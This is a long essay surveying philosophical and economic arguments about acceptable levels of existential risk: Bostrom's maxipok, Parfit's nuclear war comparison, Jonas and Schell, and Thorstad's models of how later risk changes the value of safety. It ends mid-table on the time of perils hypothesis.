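# How much existential risk is acceptable, and should eliminating it override other goals?

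## What the question asks

Existential risk is the probability of human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Researchers study possible causes such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. Governments and companies can lower the risk by funding defences, delaying or banning a technology, or more closely monitoring people who might misuse it, but each of these measures requires money, restricts liberty or deprives people of benefits. Some philosophers argue that lowering existential risk should come before almost anything else. Economists and safety regulators more often ask what level of risk a society can reasonably accept. The two questions are connected because, if lowering existential risk overrides every other goal, only the lowest achievable level is acceptable.

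### Extinction and existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he added that the extinction must be premature. Humanity will die out at some point whatever it does, if only because the universe will eventually become unable to support life. If people have by then realised a reasonably large part of their potential, Bostrom counts the ending as an "existential success" rather than an existential catastrophe.

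An existential catastrophe can also happen without human extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) gives the example of a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, so that most future people live in very poor conditions. Bostrom's list allows for such cases. Besides premature extinction, it includes civilisations that never reach technological maturity, that reach it in a hopelessly flawed way, or that reach it in good shape but later ruin their prospects. Extinction risk, meaning the risk of premature extinction, is therefore one part of existential risk.

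Two words in the definition need care. "Humanity" covers more than the biological species *Homo sapiens*. If our descendants evolved into a different species with the same intelligence and capacity for experience, neither Bostrom nor Greaves would call the change a catastrophe in itself. "Potential" is harder to define. Greaves concludes that its loss is best measured as a loss of expected value, because the best future can remain possible even after a catastrophe. If the world dictatorship had a 1% chance of being overthrown, for example, the best future would still be possible, but almost all the expected value would be gone.

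### Expected value

An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Suppose a fund can pay for one of two rescue projects. The first saves 10 lives for certain. The second has a 1% chance of saving 2,000 lives and otherwise saves nobody, so its expected value is 0.01 × 2,000, or 20 lives. Someone who ranks actions by expected value alone would choose the second project, despite the 99% chance that it fails.

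The same arithmetic makes very small chances of extinction look serious. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) considers an AI system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He gives that number great weight but does not treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still dispute whether one may multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses in this way.

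The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two quantitative senses of "risk". In the older sense, risk is the probability of an unwanted event. In the other, which engineers sometimes use, it is that probability multiplied by the event's severity, for instance the expected number of deaths. Existential risk is risk in the older sense. How bad the catastrophe would be is a separate question, and much of the disagreement is about it.

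### Three claims about priority

People who say that existential risk deserves priority may mean that reducing it is very important, is the best use of additional altruistic effort, or overrides every other goal. Different evidence would refute each claim.

The most modest claim is that reducing existential risk matters a great deal. In May 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a statement, reproduced in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks". This wording makes AI risk one priority among several without ranking them. A critic could refute the claim about existential risk in general by showing that the probability of a catastrophe is negligible, or that the catastrophe would not be so bad. Greaves collects several views that suggest extinction would not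 be so bad. On some person-affecting views, which hold that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway, people who never exist lose nothing. Other philosophers care much more about preventing suffering than about adding happiness, or think that humans do so much harm to animals that the world would be better without them.

These views weaken the case for concern about existential risk less than it may seem. Greaves expects that even people who hold them would count a permanent world tyranny as an existential catastrophe. On a person-affecting view, the deaths of 8 billion people still count. Häggström has some sympathy with arguments from the far future, but he has come to regard them as an impractical detour when the people under threat are alive now.

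The claim about the next unit of effort is a comparison, so it fails if another use of the money would do more good, however terrible extinction would be. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad compares the best global health programmes, such as malaria nets, with a hypothetical $250 billion programme of protection against biological catastrophes. In 2021 the charity evaluator GiveWell thought the health programmes could save a life for several thousand dollars, or about $100 per year of life. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie costed the biological programme in 2017, and their three models gave figures from about 13 cents to $1,600 per year of life. Thorstad reruns the models on the assumption that humanity faces a 20% risk of existential catastrophe from all sources in every century. The most favourable model then gives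 $50 to $200, which is still competitive with malaria nets, but the other two give $7,100 to $625,000, which is not. One can dispute his assumptions, but this is the right kind of argument to have about the claim. The answer can also change with the amount already spent, because the first billion dollars may buy cheap and obvious protection that the hundredth billion cannot.

Overriding priority is a much stronger claim. A goal has overriding priority if no amount of any other good can justify even the smallest loss in that goal. Philosophers call this lexical priority, after the ordering of words in a dictionary, where the second letter counts only if the first letters are the same. A single case in which people rightly accept a slightly higher existential risk for the sake of something else would refute the claim that eliminating existential risk has this priority. Bostrom sometimes comes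 close to making that claim, as when he writes that a moral case can be made for treating existential risk reduction as "strictly more important than any other global public good". But he offers maxipok, his advice to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe, only as a rule of thumb, and he explicitly says that there are other moral ends. His argument is mainly about where altruists should put their effort, and someone can accept all of it while denying that survival overrides everything else.

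### Why zero risk is unavailable

No one can eliminate existential risk. Häggström remarks that whenever he crosses a street he runs some risk of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, and he puts the chance above 10⁻³⁰. His historical example is Sarajevo in 1914, where wrong turns and chance meetings led to the First World War. Greaves gives a similar example, in which helping a stranger across the road may alter which people come to exist later, and one of them may found a permanent dictatorship a century later. She points out that refusing to help is no safer, because that too could lead to disaster by some equally unpredictable route.

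Nature also poses existential risks. Humanity has survived asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts for hundreds of thousands of years, and Bostrom infers that the chance of their destroying it in the next century is extremely small, though still above zero. He also mentions a vacuum phase transition, a change in the physical state of empty space that could spread here from a distant galaxy, and nobody has any defence against it.

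An estimate of existential risk would stay above zero even if the world were safe, because no one could be certain that it was. Before the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still counts the test as the first human-made existential risk, because the people deciding whether to go ahead did not know that. Calculations can reduce such uncertainty but not remove it. If scientists calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, the chance that they have made a serious mistake may easily be greater than that, and most of the remaining risk then comes from the possible mistake.

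These points do not fully refute the view that existential risk should override other goals. Its defender can give up on *eliminating* the risk and ask instead that people always choose the option with the lowest risk. That position is consistent, but it would require closing a school or a hospital if doing so lowered the risk by 10⁻³⁰.

Anyone who rejects that needs a rule for when to stop reducing risk. Policymakers can forbid any activity whose risk exceeds a threshold, weigh each activity's risk against its benefits, or keep spending on safety until the next reduction costs too much. A threshold is simple to state, but the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* objects that setting one without considering the benefits is implausible. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses the other two approaches. It asks what probability of extinction a benevolent planner would accept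 in return for the faster economic growth that AI might bring, and how much the planner would pay to eliminate that risk.

Safety regulators combine all three. In the framework described by the consultancy Risktec, risks above an upper limit are unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances, and risks below a lower limit are broadly acceptable. Between the limits, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Inspectors at Britain's Health and Safety Executive use established good practice as their baseline and treat cost-benefit analysis as one part of the decision. This framework may not carry over to existential risk. A society can learn from an industrial accident and tighten its rules, but Bostrom stresses that trial and error is useless against an existential catastrophe because there is no second chance.

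### Units, and two kinds of reduction

A 2% risk of extinction may be tolerable or appalling, depending on the action or period it covers. Häggström imagines that 2% is an acceptable chance of extinction for a single AI release. The same limit would presumably apply to the next release, and to those of every competing company. If each release really carried that risk, the total chance of extinction would pass 50% at the 35th. In general, the chance of extinction over N periods is 1 − (1 − r)^N, where r is the risk in each period. Thorstad gives this formula for centuries.

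The same holds for time. The Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year in its discounting calculations. This comes to 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. Growiec and Prettner note that any constant risk, however small, makes extinction certain eventually, and that the expected survival time is one divided by the yearly risk, which is a thousand years at the Stern Review's rate. A limit on risk "over all time" would therefore rule out every future in which the yearly risk stays above some fixed level, no matter how low.

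Over a long period, a reduction in risk that sounds tiny can also be a huge task. Bostrom calculates the value of reducing existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point, assuming humanity could otherwise live on Earth for another billion years. Thorstad replies that to have even that small a chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to hold its risk to roughly two in a million per century for ten million centuries in a row.

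Reductions are also ambiguous because they can be absolute or relative. Cutting a 20% risk to 18% is an *absolute* reduction of 2 percentage points and a *relative* reduction of 10%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that the $250 billion biological programme would achieve a relative reduction of 1%. On their highest estimate of the danger, about a 2% chance of catastrophe per century, that is an absolute reduction of one in 5,000. On their lowest estimate, the absolute reduction is more than 10,000 times smaller.

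### How far the estimates spread

Published estimates of the total risk differ in size, in what they count and in the period they cover. The best-known comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord attached many warnings to his figures. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the figures are meant only to show the right order of magnitude. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports the most systematic attempt, a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. It brought together experts on the various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

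| Date | Who | Event | Probability | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Martin Rees, astronomer | Collapse of civilisation by 2100 | 50% | Thorstad |
| 2008 | Participants at a conference on global catastrophes | Extinction by 2100 | 19% (median) | Bostrom |
| 2020 | Toby Ord | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 1 in 6 | *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* |
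| 2022 | Experts in the tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 6% (median) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 2022 | Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 1% (median) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| March 2026 | Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | 5% (mean) | Growiec and Prettner |

Even careful authors mix up which event and period an estimate covers. Growiec and Prettner cite Ord's one in six as a probability of extinction by 2100, which changes both. Estimates for AI alone are even less clear about the event and period. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), many experts give no period, and some use "doom" to mean extinction while others use it to mean a permanent loss of human control.

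Clearer definitions would not remove the disagreement, because the experts and superforecasters in the tournament answered identical questions and their estimates still differed by a factor of six. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, changed neither group's estimates much. The form of the question may also matter. In the online discussion of the institute's announcement, one reader cited a survey of the public in which people gave answers about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants, but nobody had tested this. If a government set a limit of 2% for the century, the superforecasters' median estimate would fall within it, while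 the experts' median would be three times the limit.

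## The case for giving survival priority over everything else

A government that put survival before everything else would not need such a limit. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *The case for reducing existential risks*, gives the simplest reason for putting survival first, which is that people can go on solving their other problems only as long as civilisation exists. That is true, but individuals also have to stay alive to do anything else, and they still risk death to climb mountains and donate kidneys. The argument therefore needs another premise. It could be that extinction would destroy so much value that hardly anything could outweigh even a small chance of it, or that nobody is entitled to risk humanity's survival at all.

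### Adding up the future

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost anyone would rank them in that order, from best to worst, but Parfit asked which difference is greater. He expected most people to say the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater.

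Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the first war. With today's population of about 8 billion, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second only 80 million more, so his answer depends on what those 80 million would go on to do. The Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so the survivors' descendants could make up nearly all the people who ever live. He added that someone who cares less about total happiness could reach the same answer, because extinction would also end science, art and moral progress. Both arguments assume that the survivors would rebuild. If they never could, the two wars would be almost equally bad, and both would be existential catastrophes.

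*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than 10¹³ potential lives. If future minds ran on computers, the loss would rise to roughly 10²⁹ potential lives per second, assuming that a star could power about 10⁴² operations per second and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷.

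Bostrom argues that these figures favor safety over haste. A delay prevents only the lives that people would have lived during it, whereas extinction prevents all future lives. If a settled universe would last a billion years, raising the probability of survival by one percentage point is worth 1% of that, or 10 million years. Bostrom says that such a reduction in existential risk would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. He concludes that standard utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being, should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

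This conclusion needs several premises. Future lives must be worth living on the whole, and creating them must count as a good thing. Value must add up across people, and a life in the distant future must count for about as much as a life today. Somebody must be able to change the probability of survival, and people must be obliged to do whatever has the highest expected value. Bostrom points out that some of these premises can be weaker. For example, only one significant part of what matters has to add up across people. He also thinks the argument still works with some discounting of future lives, but the discount would have to be very mild or fade with time. A constant rate of 1% a year divides the value of a life 10,000 years away by more than 10⁴³.

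Even if every premise is granted, the argument makes survival enormously valuable but does not give it overriding priority. Bostrom writes that the slightest effect on the probability of settling space outweighs any effect on the date, but this contradicts his own estimate that one percentage point of probability is worth 10 million years. At that rate, a safety measure that raised the probability by less than one ten-millionth of a percentage point would not justify a year's delay.

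Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom showed that the argument does not need space travel. A constant population of one billion on Earth for a billion years, with lifespans of about a century, makes 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point would therefore be worth as much as saving 100 million people (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸). Thorstad's main objection is that the 10¹⁶ lives are at stake only if humanity also survives every later danger.

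### Maxipok

Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule applies only "when pursuing the impartial good", in the wording of *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi's Forethought paper arguing against it. It is advice for someone who wants to help humanity as a whole, without favouring anyone. It does not cover what parents owe their children or whether a state may break a treaty.

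Even within that area, Bostrom denies that the rule always holds. He recommends it as an aid to setting priorities because he thinks impartial altruism is too scarce to spread over many pleasant but inefficient projects. He also contrasts it with *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Extinction is a possible result of every option, so maximin would favour whichever option goes best if extinction is on its way, which Bostrom says would mean partying as if there were no tomorrow. Maxipok avoids this because it compares how likely extinction is under each option.

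### Jonas and Schell

The philosopher Hans Jonas reached a stricter conclusion without counting future lives. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984), he held that nobody may ever gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole" (quoted in *technology philosophy and faith*, Claremont Review of Books). The word "essence" extends the ban to technologies that would keep people alive but dehumanise them. Jonas also stated the principle positively, asking people to act compatibly with "the permanence of genuine human life" (quoted in *A Reading of the conception of man in Hans Jonas' works*, 2004).

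Jonas starts from the fact that modern technology has effects far beyond what anyone can foresee, some of them irreversible. Older moral theories dealt with neighbours and the near future, where people could foresee most of the results of their actions. Jonas recommends a "heuristics of fear", which means vividly imagining what could go wrong for later generations and letting that affect present decisions.

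Jonas then argues that responsibility grows with power. His model is parents' care for a child, who can offer nothing in return. Future people can't either, so he bases the duty towards them on neither rights nor reciprocity, as the online journal Philosophy World Democracy explains. Finally, he argues that responsibility itself obliges anyone who bears it to make sure that others will be there to bear it later, and that humanity must therefore continue.

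That last step is the weakest. According to *The Ethics of Responsibility* (Theis 2019), Jonas himself believed that only metaphysics could justify the move from the fact that humans exist to the claim that they ought to. Tiarsmith (2013), in *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, a dissertation on Jonas, finds his argument untenable and argues instead that nobody can consistently hold a moral principle to be binding while being neutral about whether anyone will be left to follow it. Any binding principle would therefore include a duty to preserve its own preconditions. Tiarsmith is arguing against the philosopher Jan Narveson, who denies any obligation to keep humanity in existence. A good reply for Narveson is that a duty to keep promises binds people who make them but does not oblige anyone to keep the practice of promising alive, and the rest of morality could be conditional in the same way.

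Tiarsmith argues more successfully that denying the duty has an awkward consequence. If people have obligations to future generations but no obligation to let any come into being, then a generation that badly damaged the planet would wrong its successors, but one that damaged it so thoroughly that no successors could live would wrong no future people.

During the nuclear arms race, the American journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) defended a similar ban in *The fate of the Earth*. He granted that nobody knew whether a nuclear war would kill everyone. But he argued that because the stake was infinite, and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity", people must treat possible extinction as though it were certain. He used a thought experiment to separate this stake from the number of deaths. If a chemical sterilised everyone and did no other harm, every living person would have a full lifespan,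 but the species would still die out.

### Whether anyone could obey the ban

If extinction is an infinite loss, as Schell's arithmetic assumes, a 50% chance of it and a one-in-a-billion chance have the same expected value, so a treaty that cut the risk from the first to the second would achieve nothing. The arithmetic also gives no way to choose between nuclear deterrence and disarmament, because each leaves some chance of a war that ends humanity. Schell plainly did not want this result. *The fate of extinction arguments* (Martin, 1983) lists among the main claims of Schell's book that an all-out nuclear war might well wipe out humanity, a point Schell would not have needed if the bare possibility were enough.

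An absolute version of Jonas's ban has the same problem. If it forbids any choice that carries some chance of extinction, it forbids both building and not building a system to deflect asteroids, so nobody can obey it. A state that can push an asteroid away from the Earth may also be able to push one towards it, while leaving the system unbuilt exposes humanity to the asteroids it could have deflected.

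Defenders of the ban can weaken it so that people can obey it. They might require people to minimise the total probability of extinction, which settles the asteroid case but again demands sacrifices for trivial reductions in risk, such as closing a hospital to remove a risk of 10⁻³⁰. If they apply the ban only to credible dangers, they need to say how probable a danger must be before it counts, and the ban becomes a risk threshold. They could also forbid only the creation of new risks, but this would allow a government to do nothing about an approaching asteroid.

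It may be better to distinguish risks by their purpose. Jonas was mainly attacking the belief, as the Claremont Review of Books puts it, that technology must improve the human lot at all costs. On this reading, people may run a risk of extinction to avoid a larger one, but not to become richer or more comfortable. The asteroid programme is permissible if it lowers the total risk. People can follow this rule, but it is still extremely strict. It would seem to forbid most international air travel, which slightly raises the chance that a new disease will spread everywhere before doctors notice it, because most passengers are travelling for work or pleasure.

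### How people judge Parfit's comparison

Parfit predicted that most people would disagree with him, and Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this on 1,251 people in Britain in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They replaced nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe, and lowered the death toll in the middle outcome from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. When asked to rank the three outcomes, 83% of the control group put no catastrophe first and extinction last. These participants were then asked which difference was greater, and only 23% of them chose the difference between 80% and 100% dying.

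Other participants saw altered versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. A "salience" version reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, and a "utopia" version said that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. Schubert and his co-authors repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. They also gave the control and utopia versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause.

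Share of participants who judged the step from 80% to 100% to be the greater one:

| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | People whose top cause is existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Salience | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

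Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and tend to neglect the lost future unless someone mentions it. The evidence from sterilisation is mixed, because the rise among Americans fell just short of statistical significance. The utopia version had the largest effect, but it also assumed most of what a critic of Parfit would dispute, including that the survivors recover and that life becomes far better than it is now. Someone can accept Parfit's answer under those assumptions and still doubt that they are true. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking agreed with Parfit more often. The researchers suggest that deliberation may lead people towards his view, but this correlation cannot establish that.

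People can agree that extinction is bad, or even uniquely bad, without putting its prevention first. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024. They did not rerun Parfit's comparison, but they confirmed the 2019 study's simpler finding that a clear majority think extinction would be bad. They also found that answers about priority depend heavily on how one asks. 63% of Americans agreed with the statement that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society, but when another American sample ranked eight social issues, extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

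Participants also said how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve top priority. The median American answer was 30%, while the median estimate of the actual risk was 5%. In China the figures were 40% and 15%. Coleman and colleagues then tried to change these judgements. Asking first about a threat to a city of one million people lowered the required probability for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but participants gave extinction no more priority over other issues than before. Ten to fifteen minutes of training in expected value did not change priorities either. Their ranking may be wrong, but it does not seem to come from a simple failure to multiply the probability of extinction by the harm it would do.

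### If people who never exist lose nothing

Nearly all of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives belong to people who will exist only if humanity survives. On a person-affecting view, they lose nothing by never being born. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, lowering the risk by one-millionth of one percentage point saves 80 expected lives instead of 100 million.

Bostrom conceded much of this in 2003. Sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each living person, a loss he put in the same range as the harm from world poverty, hunger and disease. He concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian should treat existential risk as very important but not completely dominant. He added that, on the same view, the stakes could be much larger if there is even a 1% chance that future medicine will let some people alive today live for an enormously long time, because extinction would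 take that future from them. But those people also have a reason to hurry, since they may die of old age while society is being careful. Bostrom writes that a person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to balance safety against speed, while a total utilitarian should always choose safety.

Person-affecting views have a well-known difficulty of their own, which Parfit called the *non-identity problem*. Any large policy affects who meets whom and when they conceive children, so after a century or two the people alive will be entirely different from those who would have existed without it. If the policy also left them with a ruined climate, a better policy would not have made any of them better off, because they would not exist under it. Many philosophers conclude that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. This does not by itself establish Bostrom's premise, because one can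 think it better that the people of the next century are happy instead of miserable and still see no reason to add more happy people.

Creating a child who will live in constant agony seems clearly wrong, even though the child would not otherwise have existed. Many people therefore accept an asymmetry: there is a strong reason not to create miserable lives, but no comparable reason to create happy ones. If that is right, survival could turn out to be bad, because the miserable lives in a long future would count against it and the happy ones would count for nothing in its favour.

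### If survival brings suffering

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, address this worry by adding up the welfare of all sentient beings. They first imagine humanity spreading today's world across space. Most human lives seem worth living, but the lives of factory-farmed animals probably are not, and those of wild animals may not be either. The total depends on how much small animals count. In their model, the future is good if each animal is weighted by its number of neurons, but bad if it is weighted by the square root of that number.

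They are optimistic for other reasons. They expect future people to care about some of the things that people value now and to be indifferent to others, but very rarely to want what people now find terrible, so powerful technology in such hands should do more good than harm. If humanity disappeared, something worse might settle space in its place, and work against extinction often also promotes peace and international cooperation. They place little hope in survivors deciding later whether to expand, because people who would decide badly would probably control the worst futures. They judge that preventing extinction ranges from neutral to extremely good on most consequentialist views.

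The argument about preferences is less reassuring than it sounds, because indifference can be enough to cause suffering on an enormous scale. Factory farming, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves mention, came from a desire for meat, not to hurt animals.

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, is concerned with *s-risks*, scenarios of severe suffering on a scale far beyond anything in the Earth's history. He asks who bears a risk and who gains from it, rather than trying to add up the value of the future. It may be right to speed while driving an injured person to hospital, even though this slightly endangers pedestrians, but it would be much harder to justify speeding only to make somebody's pleasure more intense. Knutsson calls this kind of gain a *pure benefit*, one that does not reduce anything bad, and he suggests that a newly created happy life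 may be another example.

Applied to the long-term future, this principle counts against Bostrom's main reason for survival. A programme to fill space with happy people would expose others, without their consent, to a risk of extreme suffering for the sake of pure benefits. Knutsson therefore wants measures against extinction generally limited to those that do not raise the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. Jonas similarly refused to gamble with humanity for the sake of improvement, but he aimed to protect the species rather than to spare individuals from agony. Like Brauner and Grosse-Holz, Knutsson would support efforts to prevent war. He differs from them most over large-scale space settlement, which the s-risk literature lists among the things that make astronomical suffering more likely.

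Knutsson's principle provides only a limited argument against prioritizing survival. Protection from a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would spare people alive now terrible deaths, so it is not a pure benefit for them. The principle also doesn't support deliberately ending humanity, since killing 8 billion people without their consent is the sort of harm it condemns. And it may forbid too much. Every child faces some risk of extreme suffering, so if a happy new life is only a pure benefit, it is hard to explain why people may have children at all.

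### Ord's other reasons

In *The Precipice*, Ord argues that concern about existential risk can be justified in several ways, most of which do not require counting future lives. The most obvious reason is that an extinction event would kill everyone alive. Another is that people today have obligations to past generations. Ord borrows the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke's idea of society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn. People today have inherited knowledge, institutions and unfinished projects, and a generation that let humanity end would be failing those who handed them down.

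Ord also considers humanity's character as though the species were a single person, and finds it impatient and imprudent, like an adolescent with dangerous new powers. His last argument appeals to cosmic significance. If Earth is the only place with beings who can understand the universe and act morally, their extinction would remove those capacities from the universe.

Some psychological evidence suggests that ordinary people also value humanity's continuation for its own sake. In Coleman, Caviola and colleagues' *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, participants preferred a long human history with few people alive at once, such as one million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter and more populous one. Concern for total welfare alone would not explain that preference.

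These grounds support serious effort, but it is hard to justify overriding priority with them. The deaths of living people can be weighed against deaths from other causes. Loyalty to ancestors competes with the needs of the living, and few ancestors would want a sick child to go without medicine to make the family line slightly safer. Prudence involves proportion, so never leaving the house for fear of accidents would be imprudent. Cosmic significance might weigh more, but it depends on whether humanity is alone, which nobody knows. If intelligent life is common, human extinction would remove a smaller share of what is valuable in the universe, though it would still kill 8 billion people.

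## How the chance of later catastrophes changes the value of safety now

Preventing a catastrophe this century saves the rest of the future only if nothing else destroys it later. Curing a patient's pneumonia may give them forty more years of life, but only a few months if they also have an incurable cancer. Bostrom's calculation that cutting existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives assumes that no other catastrophe will cut the future short. Thorstad finds that when other dangers remain, a high level of risk can make safety work less valuable, and that the strongest case for this work depends on the danger ending soon.

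### Constant risk

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad starts from a model that Ord published in an appendix to *The Precipice*. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The model leaves out catastrophes that people survive. A century counts only if humanity gets through it, so this century adds v(1 − r) to the expected value of the future, the next adds v(1 − r)², and so on without end. The sum is

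V = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v, or four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Suppose a safety programme cuts this century's risk, r, by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival secures this century, worth v, and a future worth v(1 − r)/r, for a total of v/r. The programme is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv.

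Halving this century's risk is worth half a century's worth of value, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. The first cut is ten times as likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is worth only a tenth as much, so the level of risk cancels out. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain just one century's worth of value.

The value of a single century is still large. If it contains 8 billion lives, a 1% relative cut in risk is worth 80 million of them. But Thorstad also considers a relative cut of one trillionth, which on the same assumption is worth less than a hundredth of a life, and he suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

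Pessimism about the risk weakens the case for safety more when the cut is a fixed number of percentage points than when it is a fixed proportion of the risk. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × v/r, which is 0.5v if the risk starts at 2% but 0.05v if it starts at 20%.

### Lasting protection and better centuries

A safety programme might also reduce risk after this century. If it removed all risk for the next ten centuries, it would be worth 10v in the model. If it cut the risk by a fraction f in every century for ever, the gain would be f/(1 − f) × v/r. Halving the risk in every century gains v/r, which is 5v if the starting risk is 20% per century and 50v if it is 2%. A permanent 90% cut from a starting risk of 20% gains 45v. The value grows without limit only as the cut approaches 100%, and Thorstad doubts that any institution founded today could keep risk down for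 millions of years.

Thorstad also points out that such protection would require a lot from later generations. If this generation runs a one-in-ten risk, about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to bring the average down to the target of one in a million per century. Each generation would have limited ability to monitor later ones or punish them for breaking the agreement.

Later centuries might also be better than this one, with more or happier people. Thorstad considers value that grows in proportion to time, to its square, or to its cube. Cubic growth could happen if people settled space in every direction at a constant speed, since the volume they occupied would grow with the cube of time. The table gives the value of a 10% relative cut in this century's risk alone.

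| Value of later centuries | Risk 20% per century | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear growth | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic growth | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic growth | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v |

If the value of each century grows over time, safety now is worth more at every level of risk. The increase is far larger when the risk is low, because if humanity faces a 20% risk every century, it will probably not survive to the best centuries.

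Combining growth with lasting protection raises the value of safety further. With linear growth, halving the risk in every century gains 70v at a starting risk of 20% and 7,450v at 2%. With quadratic growth, the gains at those starting risks are 1,530v and about 1.7 million v. So a pessimist can place a high value on safety without assuming the danger will pass. But halving a 20% risk still leaves a 10% risk per century, at which humanity lasts about ten centuries on average, so the 1,530v would have to come from extremely fast improvement over the next few thousand years.

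### The time of perils

Thorstad thinks pessimists would do better to argue that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. He calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that many civilisations discover how to destroy themselves and that some learn to control the danger in time.

The simplest version has a 20% risk this century and 0.01% in every century afterwards. If humanity survives this century, it gains v and can expect another 9,999v from later centuries, for a total of 10,000v. The chance of surviving this century is 80%, so the future is worth 8,000v today. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 1% of 10,000v, or 100v. Under a constant 20% risk, the same cut was worth 0.05v. This century's risk is the same in both cases, but reducing it is worth 2,000 times as much when later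 risk is low.

This is why the dispute turns on the hypothesis. It also has to be true in a demanding form, because both the length of the dangerous period and the risk afterwards make a large difference. Thorstad calculates the value of a 10% relative cut in this century's risk, assuming a risk of 20% per century until the danger passes:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
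|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

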